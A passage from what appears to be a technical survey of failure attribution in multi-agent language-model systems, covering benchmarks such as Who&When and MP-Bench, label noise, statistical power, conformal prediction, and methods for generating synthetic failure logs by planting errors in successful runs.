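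|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the date | 16 weeks, success | 17 weeks, failure | 16 weeks, success |
| 6, the extra week | – | 17 weeks, failure | – |
| 7, the check | – | 16 weeks, success | – |
| Decisive error | Searcher, step 3 | Checker, step 7 | Searcher, step 3 |

(A dash means that an earlier correction has already settled the label. The table assumes that Checker approves whatever it receives unless someone corrects step 7.)

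On the Who&When reading, correcting step 3 is enough because Calculator's mistake disappears along with it. Correcting the first real mistake in any log is also enough, as long as success was still possible at that point, so the counterfactual test adds almost nothing and the annotator only has to find the first mistake. The rule even picks out mistakes that did no harm. If Searcher had reported a wrong date and corrected it before any other agent used it, fixing that report and everything after it would still produce a success. *AgentRx* (2026) avoids this problem by labelling the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

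On the AgenTracer reading, the label depends on what Calculator does next. If it adds the week in half of all reruns, a single rerun from step 3 gives Searcher the label half the time, and otherwise the search moves on to Checker. Real systems also vary between reruns. Luan and colleagues replayed recorded runs up to the labelled node, then let the system continue without correction. The same failure recurred in 80.8% of the executions, but only 52.4% of the failures recurred in all three attempts, even though the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, was set to zero.

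Developers want to know whether a particular fix would have made the run succeed, and AgenTracer's reading is closer to that question. But a dependable answer requires several reruns and a rule for how many must succeed. The Who&When reading gives a more stable label, and a person can apply it without running anything, but it assigns fault to early mistakes almost automatically.

Taken literally, TraceElephant's definition has the opposite tendency. The step that makes failure inevitable would nearly always be the last one, because an agent could in principle notice the mistake at any time before the system gives its answer. Annotators can avoid that result by blaming the agent whose job it was to catch the mistake, but they may disagree about whose job it was.

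### Failures with more than one cause

The exhibition log with two mistakes is also difficult because the wrong date and the extra week were each enough to make the answer wrong, so correcting only one doesn't help. If the system had no Checker, and Calculator always added the week, no single correction would fix the answer. C(τ) would then be empty, and the log would have no decisive error.

Other failures happen only when two actions combine. Suppose the exhibition opened on 5 April. Searcher writes the date as 5/4, with the day first, and Calculator reads it as 4 May. Changing either action would save the run, so the earliest-error rule blames Searcher, although both agents followed an ordinary convention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. It argues that no decisive step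 exists in such cases and that only the participating agents together can be held responsible.

When a log contains several attempts, the run often fails only because every attempt fails, and correcting any one of them might have saved it. Applying the earliest-error rule then tends to put the blame on the first attempt, even if a later one came much closer to succeeding. In one of the logs that Ma, Zhang and colleagues reread, the system had almost solved the task in its fourth attempt when it ran out of rounds. The published label points to step 24 of 129, where they found no obvious error.

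Omissions raise a different problem, because the log has no entry for them. Suppose Searcher reports the wrong date and the system never calls Checker. An annotator who considers the missing check the main fault has to attach the label to some other step, such as the one that submits the answer.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, deal with all these cases by giving each agent a degree of responsibility. They use a theory of causation developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Their method looks for a minimal set of actions X whose change would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding a set of other events W as they were. The degree of responsibility is

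ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where |X| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. An agent receives the highest value from any such set that contains one of its actions. In the system without a Checker, preventing the failure takes two changes, so Searcher and Calculator each receive 1/2. In the case of the misread date, either change is enough and both agents receive 1. The values are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1. A missing check counts as an event in its own right, provided that some agent had a duty to perform it. The method also excludes actions whose effects never reached the outcome, such as a wrong date that Searcher corrected in time.

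These degrees describe a failure better than a single name does, but they are hard to establish. Exact results require components that behave identically when rerun, and the formal problem is so hard in general that Du and Chen limit the exhaustive calculation to the part of the record that led to the outcome. A judge that gives two agents 1/2 each also gets no credit when accuracy is measured against a single label.

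### Keeping every expert's answer

MP-Bench, by In, Kim and colleagues, takes a simpler approach and keeps the verdicts of all three experts. The team deliberately gave the experts no shared view of the right strategy. In the paper's opening example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first. Another accepts starting by writing code, and therefore faults a different step.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. According to In, Kim and colleagues, failures of multi-agent systems often have several valid explanations.

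The figures probably overstate how far the experts disagreed about what went wrong. An expert who marks two steps and another who marks six must differ on at least four, even if both would name the same step as the main cause. SymFail's annotators had practised with shared rules and had to choose one node, and they all chose the same one in almost three quarters of the logs. Some of the single votes in MP-Bench may also be mistakes, which we can't tell apart from correct minority views using the votes alone.

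MP-Bench turns the votes into a ranking, with the steps that all three experts marked at the top. A judge produces its own ranking from several answers to the same log, and the score, called nDCG, measures how well the two match. Each step contributes its votes divided by log₂(r + 1), where r is its place in the judge's ranking. The sum is then divided by the best possible sum. Suppose that three experts marked step 3 of the exhibition log, two marked step 7 and one marked step 5. A judge that ranks them 7, 3, 5 scores

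(2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2) / (3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2) = 0.92.

The same judge would score 0 if the dataset accepted only step 3 and the judge could give only its first choice. The results below use a stricter version of nDCG, which gives extra weight to steps with many votes and counts only the first five places.

| Judge | Hand-designed system | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
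| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best mix of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Mixtures of models did better than repeated answers from one model, and combinations of models from different families gained the most. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 compare the judges' explanations with the experts', and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 8 out of 10. They argue that language models had done badly on Who&When because of the assumption of one right answer, not a lack of ability.

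The results show that these models find steps experts consider important, but they don't establish that argument, because the models were newer than those in the original Who&When study and nDCG, unlike step-level accuracy, gives partial credit. A fairer test would score the same answers on the same logs with both metrics. It would also help to know whether models disagree with one another for the same reasons experts do, since random errors also produce disagreement.

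A practical objection to keeping several answers is that a developer has to start reading the log of a failed run somewhere, and one good suggestion is more helpful than a list of six possible causes. MP-Bench offers a starting point, the step with the most votes, though three experts may all have marked a conspicuous symptom rather than the cause. A single label works well enough when several corrections would each have saved the run, because any of them is a good place to begin. It works badly when two mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, because the developer fixes one and the system still fails. It makes sense for a judge to recommend one step first, but much less sense to score every other answer as wrong in a test.

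### How wrong labels limit a perfect judge

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a judge that always finds the true decisive error will disagree with every wrong label, so its measured accuracy will be 1 − e. If two steps in a log are equally defensible answers and the dataset accepts only one, even an ideal judge can only guess between them, and will score 1/2 on that log on average.

The 29 logs that Ma, Zhang and colleagues reread give an idea of the possible effect.

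| Assumption about the 29 labels | Highest expected score |
|---|---|
| All are right | 100% |
| The 7 with no clear error are wrong | 22/29 = 76% |
| Those 7 are wrong, and the other 7 uncertain logs have two defensible steps each | 18.5/29 = 64% |
| All 14 uncertain labels are wrong | 15/29 = 52% |

Even the lowest of these limits is above the 36% step-level accuracy Opus 5 reached on Who&When's hand-designed logs. Wrong labels therefore can't account for all of the judges' errors, and GPT-5 missed nearly half of the labels the re-annotators considered certain. But if a judge scored 70% on these logs, wrong labels might account for all of its remaining errors.

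Wrong labels also blur comparisons between judges. Let a be a judge's true accuracy, and let c be the probability that, when both the judge and the label are wrong, they name the same step. If labels are equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard logs, the measured accuracy m is

m = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)c.

If two judges have the same c, the measured difference between their scores is their true difference multiplied by 1 − e − ec. With e = 24%, a true lead of 10 percentage points appears as 7.6 points if c = 0 and as 6.4 points if c = 0.5. A lead of 6.4 points is easy to miss in a set of 184 logs.

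When c is high, the wrong judge can also score well. In *CUADebug* (2026), the annotators of CUAErrorBench could see a machine-proposed label. If they accepted some wrong proposals, a judge built on a similar model would gain points by repeating them. A judge trained on such labels could even score above 1 − e by learning the annotators' mistakes along with their correct answers.

Where nobody has reread the logs, agreement between experts gives a rough estimate of e. If each expert finds the true step with probability p, and no two make the same mistake, two experts agree on p² of the logs and three on p³. The TraceElephant figure suggests that two experts agree on about 64% of logs, which gives p = 0.8. In SymFail, three experts agree on 73.9%, which gives p = 0.9. If one such expert labelled each log, a perfect judge would score between 80% and 90%, or less if experts share some mistakes.

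Teams that keep every annotator's label can measure more directly how much results depend on whose label they use. Zhang, Feng and colleagues have labels from more than one person for 294 of the LongRCA Bench logs. They repeatedly choose one of those labels at random for each log and score six methods against the chosen labels.

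## What can a few hundred labelled logs show about a method?

Even if every label in a dataset were right, a judge's score would depend on which failures happened to be in the dataset. Another 58 failures from the same system would give a somewhat different score. The size of this sampling error depends mainly on the number of logs, so anyone who knows that number can calculate it.

### The margin around one score

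In the main comparison by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the best method found the exact step in five of the 58 Magentic-One logs. That is 8.6%. (The paper prints 8.77%, which is five out of 57.) A Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit such a result. If p is the share of correct answers, n the number of logs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

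For five correct answers out of 58, this gives

(0.086 + 0.033 ± 1.96 × 0.0405) / 1.066 = 0.112 ± 0.075,

or about 4% to 19%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for scores near zero. A judge with no correct answers would get an interval of zero width, as if 58 logs had proved that it could never succeed.

Choosing a step at random would be right in 4.2% of these logs, which is inside the interval. Random guessing would find five or more of the 58 steps about 9% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the best method of early 2025 did better than guessing on long logs.

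### Comparing two judges on the same logs

Most papers want to show that one judge is better than another. When both have read the same logs, only the logs where exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Let ψ be the share of such logs and d the difference between the two accuracies. The standard error of d is

√((ψ − d²)/n), or roughly √(ψ/n) when the gap is small.

A gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap will sometimes fall below the true one, so a study that wants an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) needs a true gap 0.84 standard errors larger. Together these give

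d = 2.80 √(ψ/n), or n = 7.85 ψ/d².

If the judges differ in correctness on 30% of the logs, then ψ = 0.30, and the requirements are as follows.

| Number of logs | True gap needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 58 (Magentic-One logs in Who&When) | 20 points |
| 126 (CaptainAgent logs in Who&When) | 14 points |
| 184 (all of Who&When) | 11 points |
| 1,140 (LongRCA Bench) | 4.5 points |
| About 2,600 | 3 points |

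The formula assumes that the logs are independent, that the labels are right, and that the researchers chose the comparison before they saw any results. The 30% disagreement rate is also an assumption. Two prompts for the same model may disagree less often. The required gap on 58 logs falls to 14 points at a disagreement rate of 15% and rises to 26 points at 50%.

Low power also distorts published results. On 58 logs with 30% disagreement, an observed gap must reach 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is five points, every significant result will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.8.

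### What an interval leaves out

The logs in Who&When are not fully independent. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 98 GAIA and 28 AssistantBench questions among the CaptainAgent logs, and 30 and 28 among the Magentic-One logs. Both subsets draw on the same validation questions, so some questions probably appear twice, and a question that makes one log hard to diagnose may also make the other hard to diagnose. If logs come in groups of m and correctness within a group has correlation r, the sampling variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With r = 0.3, 184 logs in pairs would carry about as much information as 142 independent ones.

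Larger groups make this worse. Zhao and colleagues left Who&When Pro out of CatchBench partly because its files do not show which injected failures started from the same successful run, so nobody can correct for the overlap.

The 58 hand-designed logs also all come from Magentic-One, so the interval of 4% to 19% applies only to other Magentic-One failures on similar questions. No formula can extend it to hand-designed systems in general, because the sample includes only one such system.

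Splitting a small set into subgroups makes the estimates for each subgroup much less precise. If the 184 failures were spread evenly over the 14 failure types in MAST, each type would have about 13. If a judge got six of those 13 right, the interval for its accuracy would run from 23% to 71%, and types with fewer failures would have even wider intervals. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs into five levels of length, with about 12 logs per level on average, and found that accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest. Longer logs probably are harder, but zero correct answers out of 12 would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to 24%.

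#### Tuning on the test set

Who&When has no separate set of logs for choosing a method's settings, and dozens of methods and models have now been through the same 184. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good configurations, and any two of them disagree on 30% of the logs. By luck alone, the best one will score about 10 points above the average of the 20 on the Magentic-One logs, and about five points above it on the full set. (This assumes that the configurations' deviations from the average are independent. Closely related settings would produce a smaller effect.)

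Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much selection can matter in *StepFinder*. Their method trains a small neural network on synthetic failures to give every step of a log an error score. They chose its settings by grid search, separately for the two halves of Who&When, and the learning rate for one half is 100 times that for the other. They also report exact-step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs for configurations selected on different measures. The configuration with the best exact-step accuracy scores 23.0%, while the one that most often has the right step among its top three scores 16.7%. A developer with a new system would have no labelled test set for choosing between them.

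#### Leakage

Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer language models may have been trained on its logs and labels. The questions are public too, and a model that has memorized the answer to a GAIA question has an advantage even if it wasn't trained on the log, because it can look for the step where the agents departed from that answer.

Methods trained for attribution can have a similar advantage. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on new runs by CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, using questions from the same validation sets as Who&When. The runs differ from the test logs, but the network may still learn where these two systems tend to go wrong on these questions. Zhu and colleagues kept their training and test questions strictly separate. We can't tell from either design how large the effect is. Measuring it would take newly labelled failures on questions that the judge cannot have seen.

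### CatchBench, a board with intervals

CatchBench handles uncertainty unusually well on its board for natural failures. The board uses the 126 CaptainAgent logs from Who&When and ranks methods by how often their first choice is the labelled step. The methods include 11 language models and several that rank steps by their position or connections to other steps. Scores run from 4.8% to 45.2%, where random choice would score 11.9%. Zhao and colleagues publish the difference and a 95% interval for each comparison the board records.

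GPT-5.5 ranks first, with the correct step in 57 of 126 logs (45%). The interval for its accuracy is about 37% to 54%, and the intervals for its differences from the next three models all include zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that the results cannot establish the order of the top models. But the best method that uses only the structure of the log scores 21.1%, and GPT-5.5's 24-point lead over it is far too large to be explained by sampling error on 126 logs.

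A smaller comparison shows why the intervals are useful. One entrant ranks steps by features of the execution, without a language model. On the first choice, it beats ranking by position alone by 5.2 points. The interval runs from −0.3 to 11.0, so this lead could be noise. When the labelled step only has to be among the first three choices, the lead is 9.8 points and the interval, from 3.5 to 16.7, excludes zero.

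CatchBench records 138 comparisons across all its boards and does not correct the intervals for the number of comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, about seven intervals would exclude zero on average.

Even the random baseline is uncertain. Four papers put the accuracy of random guessing on the CaptainAgent logs at 11.9%, 15.1%, 16.4% and 19.1%. Small differences in which steps count as candidates may explain part of the spread. Chance also explains part of it, because at least three of the papers measured the figure by making random guesses, and one pass through 126 logs can easily give a result six points from the expected value. The expected value can be calculated exactly by dividing one by the number of steps in each log and averaging the results.

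Scores also vary with how a judge receives the log. CatchBench cuts each step to 1,500 characters and asks for one answer. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets GPT-5.5 open the files itself and reports 51.6% on the same subset, eight more correct logs than on CatchBench. Two newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested outside the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% on repeated runs. A difference of a few points between papers may therefore not reflect which model is better.

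### Scores on Who&When, 2025 and 2026

The results that first made the task look hard were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, both from GPT-4o but using a different method for each. Each result is an unweighted average of four scores, from testing on two subsets of logs with and without the correct answer to the user's question. The 58 Magentic-One logs therefore count as much as the 126 CaptainAgent logs. Weighting by the number of logs would raise the step score to about 16.5%. Random guessing, averaged in the original way, gets 20.6% of agents and 11.6% of steps, so the original step score was only 2.6 percentage points above chance, compared with 32.9 for agents.

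Showing the judge the correct answer can greatly improve its accuracy. With the step-by-step method, GPT-4o found 25.5% of the faulty steps in CaptainAgent logs when it had the answer and 15.3% when it didn't. For AgenTracer, Zhu and colleagues quote 42.9% with the answer and 37.3% without. On the Magentic-One logs, AgenTracer scored 20.7% with or without the answer.

The table gives some of the highest step scores from 2026. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published scores.

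| Judge | Logs | Exact step | 95% interval | Correct answer given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 52.7% | 46–60% | Not listed as an input |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | CaptainAgent, apparently 63 | 52.4% | 40–64% | Not listed as an input |
| GPT-5.5, opening files itself | CaptainAgent, 126 | 51.6% | 43–60% | Unclear |
| ReCast | CaptainAgent, 124 | 45.4% | 37–54% | Not listed as an input |
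| Opus 4.8 | Magentic-One, apparently 28 | 39.3% | 24–58% | Not listed as an input |
| ReCast | Magentic-One, 58 | 33.3% | 23–46% | Not listed as an input |

Deng and colleagues' DeFA has the best result on the full set, and it also identifies the right agent in 72.3% of the logs. It first maps which steps use information from which earlier ones, then traces how a suspected error spread. Like earlier methods, it does worse on long logs, finding only 17.2% of the labelled steps in logs of 33 to 130 steps.

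The scores for GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 4.8 come from Zheng and colleagues. All their percentages are multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which suggests that they tested on about half of each subset and used the rest to train the other methods they studied. On sets this small, rankings depend on single logs. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by 11 correct steps to 10 on the Magentic-One logs, and GPT-5.6 Terra leads Opus 5 by 33 to 32 on the CaptainAgent logs.

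#### Which gaps exceed the noise

The improvement since 2025, from about 15% to 53% on 184 logs, is far too large to be sampling error, although leakage and repeated tuning may account for some of it.

Gaps between recent methods are harder to judge, because their size matters less than how often the methods disagree. If one method finds x more steps than another, and exactly one of the two is right in D logs, the lead is significant when x/√D exceeds 1.96. A reader who doesn't know D can calculate how large it could be before a published lead stops being significant.

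| Comparison | Logs | Lead | Significant if the methods disagree on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA over binary search, GLM-5.2 | 184 | 21.2 points | Any share |
| DeFA over the runner-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 184 | 9.8 points | 46% of logs |
| DeFA over the runner-up, GLM-5.2 | 184 | 9.2 points | 41% |
| DeFA over the runner-up, Qwen3.8-Max | 184 | 7.6 points | 28% |
| StepFinder over the best other network | 58 | 10.4 points | 16% |
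| ReCast over the runner-up | 58 | 9.2 points | 13% |
| ReCast over the runner-up | 124 | 5.7 points | 10% |
| StepFinder over the best other network | 126 | 4.8 points | 7% |

If the successes of two methods were unrelated, and their accuracies were 53% and 43%, exactly one of them would be right on about half the logs. In practice the share is smaller, because some logs are easier than others for all methods. DeFA's lead over the runner-up is therefore probably real with two of the three models and uncertain with Qwen3.8-Max. DeFA comes first with all three models, which is further evidence of a real lead, but the three tests are not independent because they use the same logs.

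The leads of ReCast and StepFinder over their closest rivals would be statistically significant only if the rivals were implausibly similar to them. Both methods may be better, but Who&When can't show it. Jin and colleagues report a margin with each score, such as 45.4% ± 2.0, but it covers only the variation across three training runs with different random seeds. Having only 124 logs adds a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than twice that margin.

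Raj and colleagues' main proposal is to keep asking a judge to look for evidence it has not yet read. One of their tests has the same problem, because it used only 33 TELBench logs. The extra searching raised GPT-5.5 from six correct answers to eight and Opus 4.8 from three to five, but gains of two could easily be due to chance. On the CaptainAgent logs, which are short enough to read in one go, the same procedure lowered GPT-5.5 from 65 correct answers to 55.

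### Conformal attribution

A judge that finds the right step only half the time might be more useful if it returned several candidates with a measure of their reliability. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a general technique that uses labelled examples to turn unreliable scores into sets with a known success rate. If the user sets the error rate α to 0.2, the method returns a run of consecutive steps that contains the labelled step at least 80% of the time.

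In the version that works best on Who&When, the set always starts at step 1, and the method decides how much of the end to cut off:

1. A judge gives every step a suspicion score. The method adds these up from the first step onwards and divides by the length of the log.
2. For each of n labelled calibration logs, it records the running total at the labelled step.
3. It sorts the n totals and takes the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
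4. For a new log, it keeps steps for as long as the running total stays at or below the threshold.

Suppose the suspicion scores for the eight steps of the exhibition log are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The running total, divided by eight, is 0.088 at step 3, 0.138 at step 5 and 0.150 at step 6. With nine calibration logs and α = 0.2, k is 8. If the eighth-smallest calibration total is 0.14, the method returns steps 1 to 5, which include the decisive error at step 3.

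The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the judge, though a poor judge produces longer sets. If the new log comes from the same source as the nine calibration logs, its total at the true step is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. In general, the probability of including the labelled step lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

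The number of calibration logs limits the guarantee in two ways. There must be at least 1/α − 1 of them, which means four for 80% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the method has to return the whole log. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that a team might have drawn, and a team has only one. For a target of 80%, the success rate that a particular team gets will usually (95% of the time) fall within these ranges:

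| Calibration logs | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 29, half of the Magentic-One logs | 64–92% |
| 92, half of Who&When | 72–88% |
| 1,000 | 78–82% |

On Who&When, the sets are still too long to save much reading. At 80% coverage, the best version removed 31% of the steps on average, which would leave about 20 steps of a 29-step log. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on a separate test with maths problems it found the error no better than random guessing would. Much of the 31% therefore probably comes from cutting off the ends of logs, which is usually safe because decisive errors in Who&When tend to occur early. A current model might give shorter sets. They could not train a specialised judge, because 184 logs are too few for training, calibration and testing.

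The guarantee no longer holds if the new logs differ from the calibration logs, for instance because a developer uses a different system or has changed the language model. It also covers the step that the annotators chose, even if they chose the wrong one.

### What small sets can settle

A lead of more than 1.96/√n is significant however often two judges disagree, because the uncertainty is greatest when they disagree on every log, and the threshold already assumes that. The threshold is 26 points for 58 logs, 17 for 126 and 14 for 184. DeFA's lead over the three original methods is above it with GLM-5.2, as is GPT-5.5's lead over the structural methods on CatchBench.

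Small sets are also useful for refuting strong claims. If a vendor says its judge finds the decisive error in 90% of failures, a score of 47 or fewer on 58 representative logs is enough to reject the claim. Confirming the claim is much harder. Even with a perfect score on 58 logs, the true accuracy could be 94%, and the result would apply only to systems like the one that produced the logs.

For the same reason, a few hundred natural failures are useful for checking results on synthetic ones. With GLM-5.2, DeFA finds 80.3% of the labelled steps in 300 synthetic text logs from Who&When Pro and 52.7% in the 184 natural logs of Who&When, a difference of 28 points (95% interval roughly 19 to 36). The Who&When Pro logs are shorter, which probably explains part of the difference, but 184 logs are enough to show that a score on this synthetic set does not carry over unchanged to these natural failures.

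## How are synthetic failure logs made?

Researchers make most synthetic failure logs by planting an error in a successful run. The main advantage is in labelling, because they know in advance which agent and step contain the error. With a natural failure, annotators have to work backwards from a wrong answer to its cause, and even trained annotators sometimes disagree.

A planted error also comes with a corrected run as evidence, because researchers start from a successful run and add the error to it. For a natural failure, annotators normally have to imagine the corrected run. If researchers change 10 March to 3 March in a successful version of the exhibition run, undoing the change restores the success, provided that the agents would otherwise behave as they did the first time.

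Generating synthetic logs can be much cheaper than paying experts to label logs. For *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made about 2,260 logs with planted errors, using more than three billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At an assumed average price of one dollar per million tokens, that is about 3,000 dollars, or about 1.30 dollars per log. If experts are paid 50 dollars an hour, labelling one log costs about 22 dollars at Who&When's pace and 60 dollars at MP-Bench's, where three people read every log. Yu and colleagues also had four people spend more than 120 hours judging whether the planted errors looked genuine. At the same hourly rate, that check would have cost about twice as much as generating the logs.

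Researchers can also produce rare errors on demand. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted the 14 types of failure from MAST, and even the rarest occurs 1,513 times in their dataset. Splitting Who&When evenly among the 14 types would give 13 cases of each. If a judge got half the cases of a type right, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points with 1,513 independent cases and about 25 points with 13.

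A set with equal numbers of each type has the wrong mix for predicting a judge's overall accuracy in practice, but anyone who knows the natural mix can correct for that. If a_k is the judge's accuracy on type k and w_k is that type's share of natural failures, then

expected accuracy = Σ w_k a_k.

A judge that finds 90% of skipped checks and 40% of misread sources scores 65% on a set of planted errors split evenly between the two types. If misread sources make up four fifths of natural failures and skipped checks make up the rest, the judge's expected accuracy on natural failures is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones of the same type.

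Planting errors also lets researchers run controlled experiments. They can put the same misread date at step 3 of one run and step 30 of another, and see how much harder the longer log is for a judge. When a new generation of models appears, the same program can produce a new dataset in days, whereas people would have to label the new logs from scratch.

### Corrupting agents and running the task again

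Kong and colleagues build their dataset, also called Aegis, in four stages:

1. They run six multi-agent frameworks on tasks from six benchmarks and keep the runs that succeed. All the agents use GPT-4o-mini with the temperature set to zero and a fixed random seed, so that the runs vary as little as possible.
2. For each successful run, they draw up several injection plans. A plan lists one or more agents and the types of error each should make.
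3. They run the task again. Extra code around the agents intercepts those in the plan, and a language model called the manipulator either alters what an agent receives before it acts or replaces what it produces.
4. They check the final answer and keep the log only if the run has failed. The injection plan becomes the label.

The manipulator fits the error to the task. It may add an infinite loop in a programming task, or a plausible but wrong calculation in a maths problem. It runs at a temperature of 0.7 so that repeated attacks differ.

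Because the label copies the plan, it names each corrupted agent and its types of error but gives no step. Most logs contain more than one planted error. The 9,533 logs have 24,843 in total, or 2.6 each. Kong and colleagues report how often the attempts succeeded in five of the six frameworks:

| Framework | Agents | Agents corrupted, on average | Attempts that made the run fail | Attempts per log kept | Logs |
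|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | 3 | 1.9 | 76.5% | 1.3 | 2,404 |
| Magentic-One | 5 | 1.0 | 54.5% | 1.8 | 449 |
| MacNet | 4 | 3.6 | 51.4% | 1.9 | 2,359 |
| AgentVerse | 4 | 3.0 | 43.8% | 2.3 | 1,995 |
| DyLAN | 4 | 2.9 | 34.1% | 2.9 | 1,845 |

(The remaining 481 logs come from the sixth framework, SmolAgents. The column of attempts per log is one divided by the success rate.)

At these rates, the 9,052 logs in the table took about 18,500 attempts to produce. Discarding half of the attempts is practical when a program makes them, but it would not be if people had to read every log.

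MacNet's figures are odd because the system still gave the right answer almost half the time after the manipulator corrupted nearly all of its agents. Many of the planted errors must do little harm on their own, yet the label on a failed run lists all of them. Kong and colleagues suggest that DyLAN's low failure rate may reflect an ability to correct itself, which would make its failures the hardest to produce.

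The filter is only as reliable as the check on the final answer. For most of the benchmarks, a program compares numbers or letters, or runs the finished code against tests. For GAIA, which supplies 954 of the logs, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. If it wrongly rejects a correct answer, the log enters the dataset with a harmless corruption labelled as the cause of a failure that never happened.

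Starting from successes also limits the dataset to tasks that the agents can solve, so it contains no failures on tasks that were too hard for GPT-4o-mini. Two sets of maths problems, MATH and GSM8K, supply 40% of the Aegis logs. Only 10% come from GAIA, whose questions are closer to an assistant's everyday work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a simpler procedure for the injected failures in their AgenTracer dataset, which also contains natural failures that a model has corrected. A program selects up to K random steps from a successful run. It corrupts the first of them, simulates everything that follows, and checks the outcome. If the run still succeeds, the program restores the original step and tries the next one. Once a corruption makes the run fail, the program stores the log, labelled with the corrupted step and the agent that took it, and moves on to another run.

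If each corruption independently has a 30% chance of causing failure, five tries will produce a log from about 83% of the successful runs (1 − 0.7⁵). AgenTracer produces at most one injected log from each successful run. Aegis produces several from each, so its dataset is larger but its logs are less independent. The full AgenTracer dataset has just over 2,000 logs, from six frameworks and six sets of tasks.

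The program chooses steps at random, but the filter removes errors that the agents repair, so the labels in the finished dataset are not evenly spread over the run. Suppose Checker catches a wrong opening date at step 3 half the time, while no agent can catch a wrong number in the final answer at step 8. With one try per run, step 8 will then appear as the label twice as often as step 3.

### Replaying the run up to the error

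When Aegis restarts a task, the agents may act differently even before the manipulator intervenes. Kong and colleagues rely on the zero temperature and the fixed seed to prevent this. Those settings help, but the reruns by Luan and colleagues showed that they don't guarantee the same behaviour. If Searcher opens a different website the second time and finds a wrong closing date there, the run may fail for a reason unrelated to the planted error.

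*Who&When Pro* removes this source of doubt with prefix replay. The system doesn't generate the steps before the error again. It takes them from the record, so they are the same steps that led to a success the first time. The procedure has five parts:

1. Record a successful run, including every message and tool result.
2. Choose a step and a type of error.
3. Reproduce the recorded steps up to that point exactly.
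4. Insert the error and let the agents continue on their own.
5. Keep the log if the final outcome has changed from success to failure.

Messages are easy to replay because they are only text, but tool calls are harder. A search engine may return different results the next day, and the text of the log doesn't restore the state of the browser after an agent has clicked through a website. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of when a reconstructed run is faithful enough for later analysis, reports that Who&When Pro deals with this by reusing stored tool results and checking the replay of browser sessions.

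Replaying stored steps also saves money because it needs no new calls to a language model. If the error is at step 3 of the exhibition run, the system only has to generate steps 4 to 8. After the error, however, the agents are as unpredictable as in any other run.

Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures from 26 benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks. They include runs with images and video as well as text, and some come from single-agent systems. Each label gives the agent, the step and one of 18 error types, which cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Jin and colleagues, who tested their judge on the text half of the dataset, report that it covers 16 of the benchmarks, eight of the frameworks and 14 of the error types.

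| Kind of task | Text logs | Average number of agent actions | Longest log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 2,446 | 3.7 | 17 |
| Searching for information | 1,641 | 5.6 | 31 |
| Science and maths | 1,517 | 5.6 | 30 |
| Coding | 342 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Acting in a simulated world | 311 | 30.0 | 30 |
| All | 6,257 | 5.9 | 31 |

These counts leave out tool results and other entries that no language model wrote. Even so, the logs are short. A judge that picks an action at random in a coding log has a one in three chance of finding the error. The method doesn't require short runs, since a program can plant an error in a 150-step run as easily as in a three-step one. But long runs cost more to continue and give the agents more chances to recover.

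Jin and colleagues also describe AFTraj-2K, a dataset built from more strictly checked runs. It has 1,162 successful runs and 1,114 failures, some injected and some natural, in coding, maths and general assistance. A successful run qualifies only if its answer is right, it completed properly and its steps are coherent. These checks are worthwhile because runs that end with a correct answer can still contain harmful errors, as many did in TELBench. If a successful run already contains a mistake, an exact replay copies that mistake into the failed run, and a judge may then identify a real error but get no credit for it.

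### Transplanting a labelled error

The methods so far start from a list of error types, which gives the manipulator a lot of freedom. Yu and colleagues instead start from particular errors that people have found in natural failures. They found that more than 80% of the failures in Who&When have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (the maximum is 1) to another failure in the dataset. If errors recur in this way, an error from one run should also look natural in another run of the same kind.

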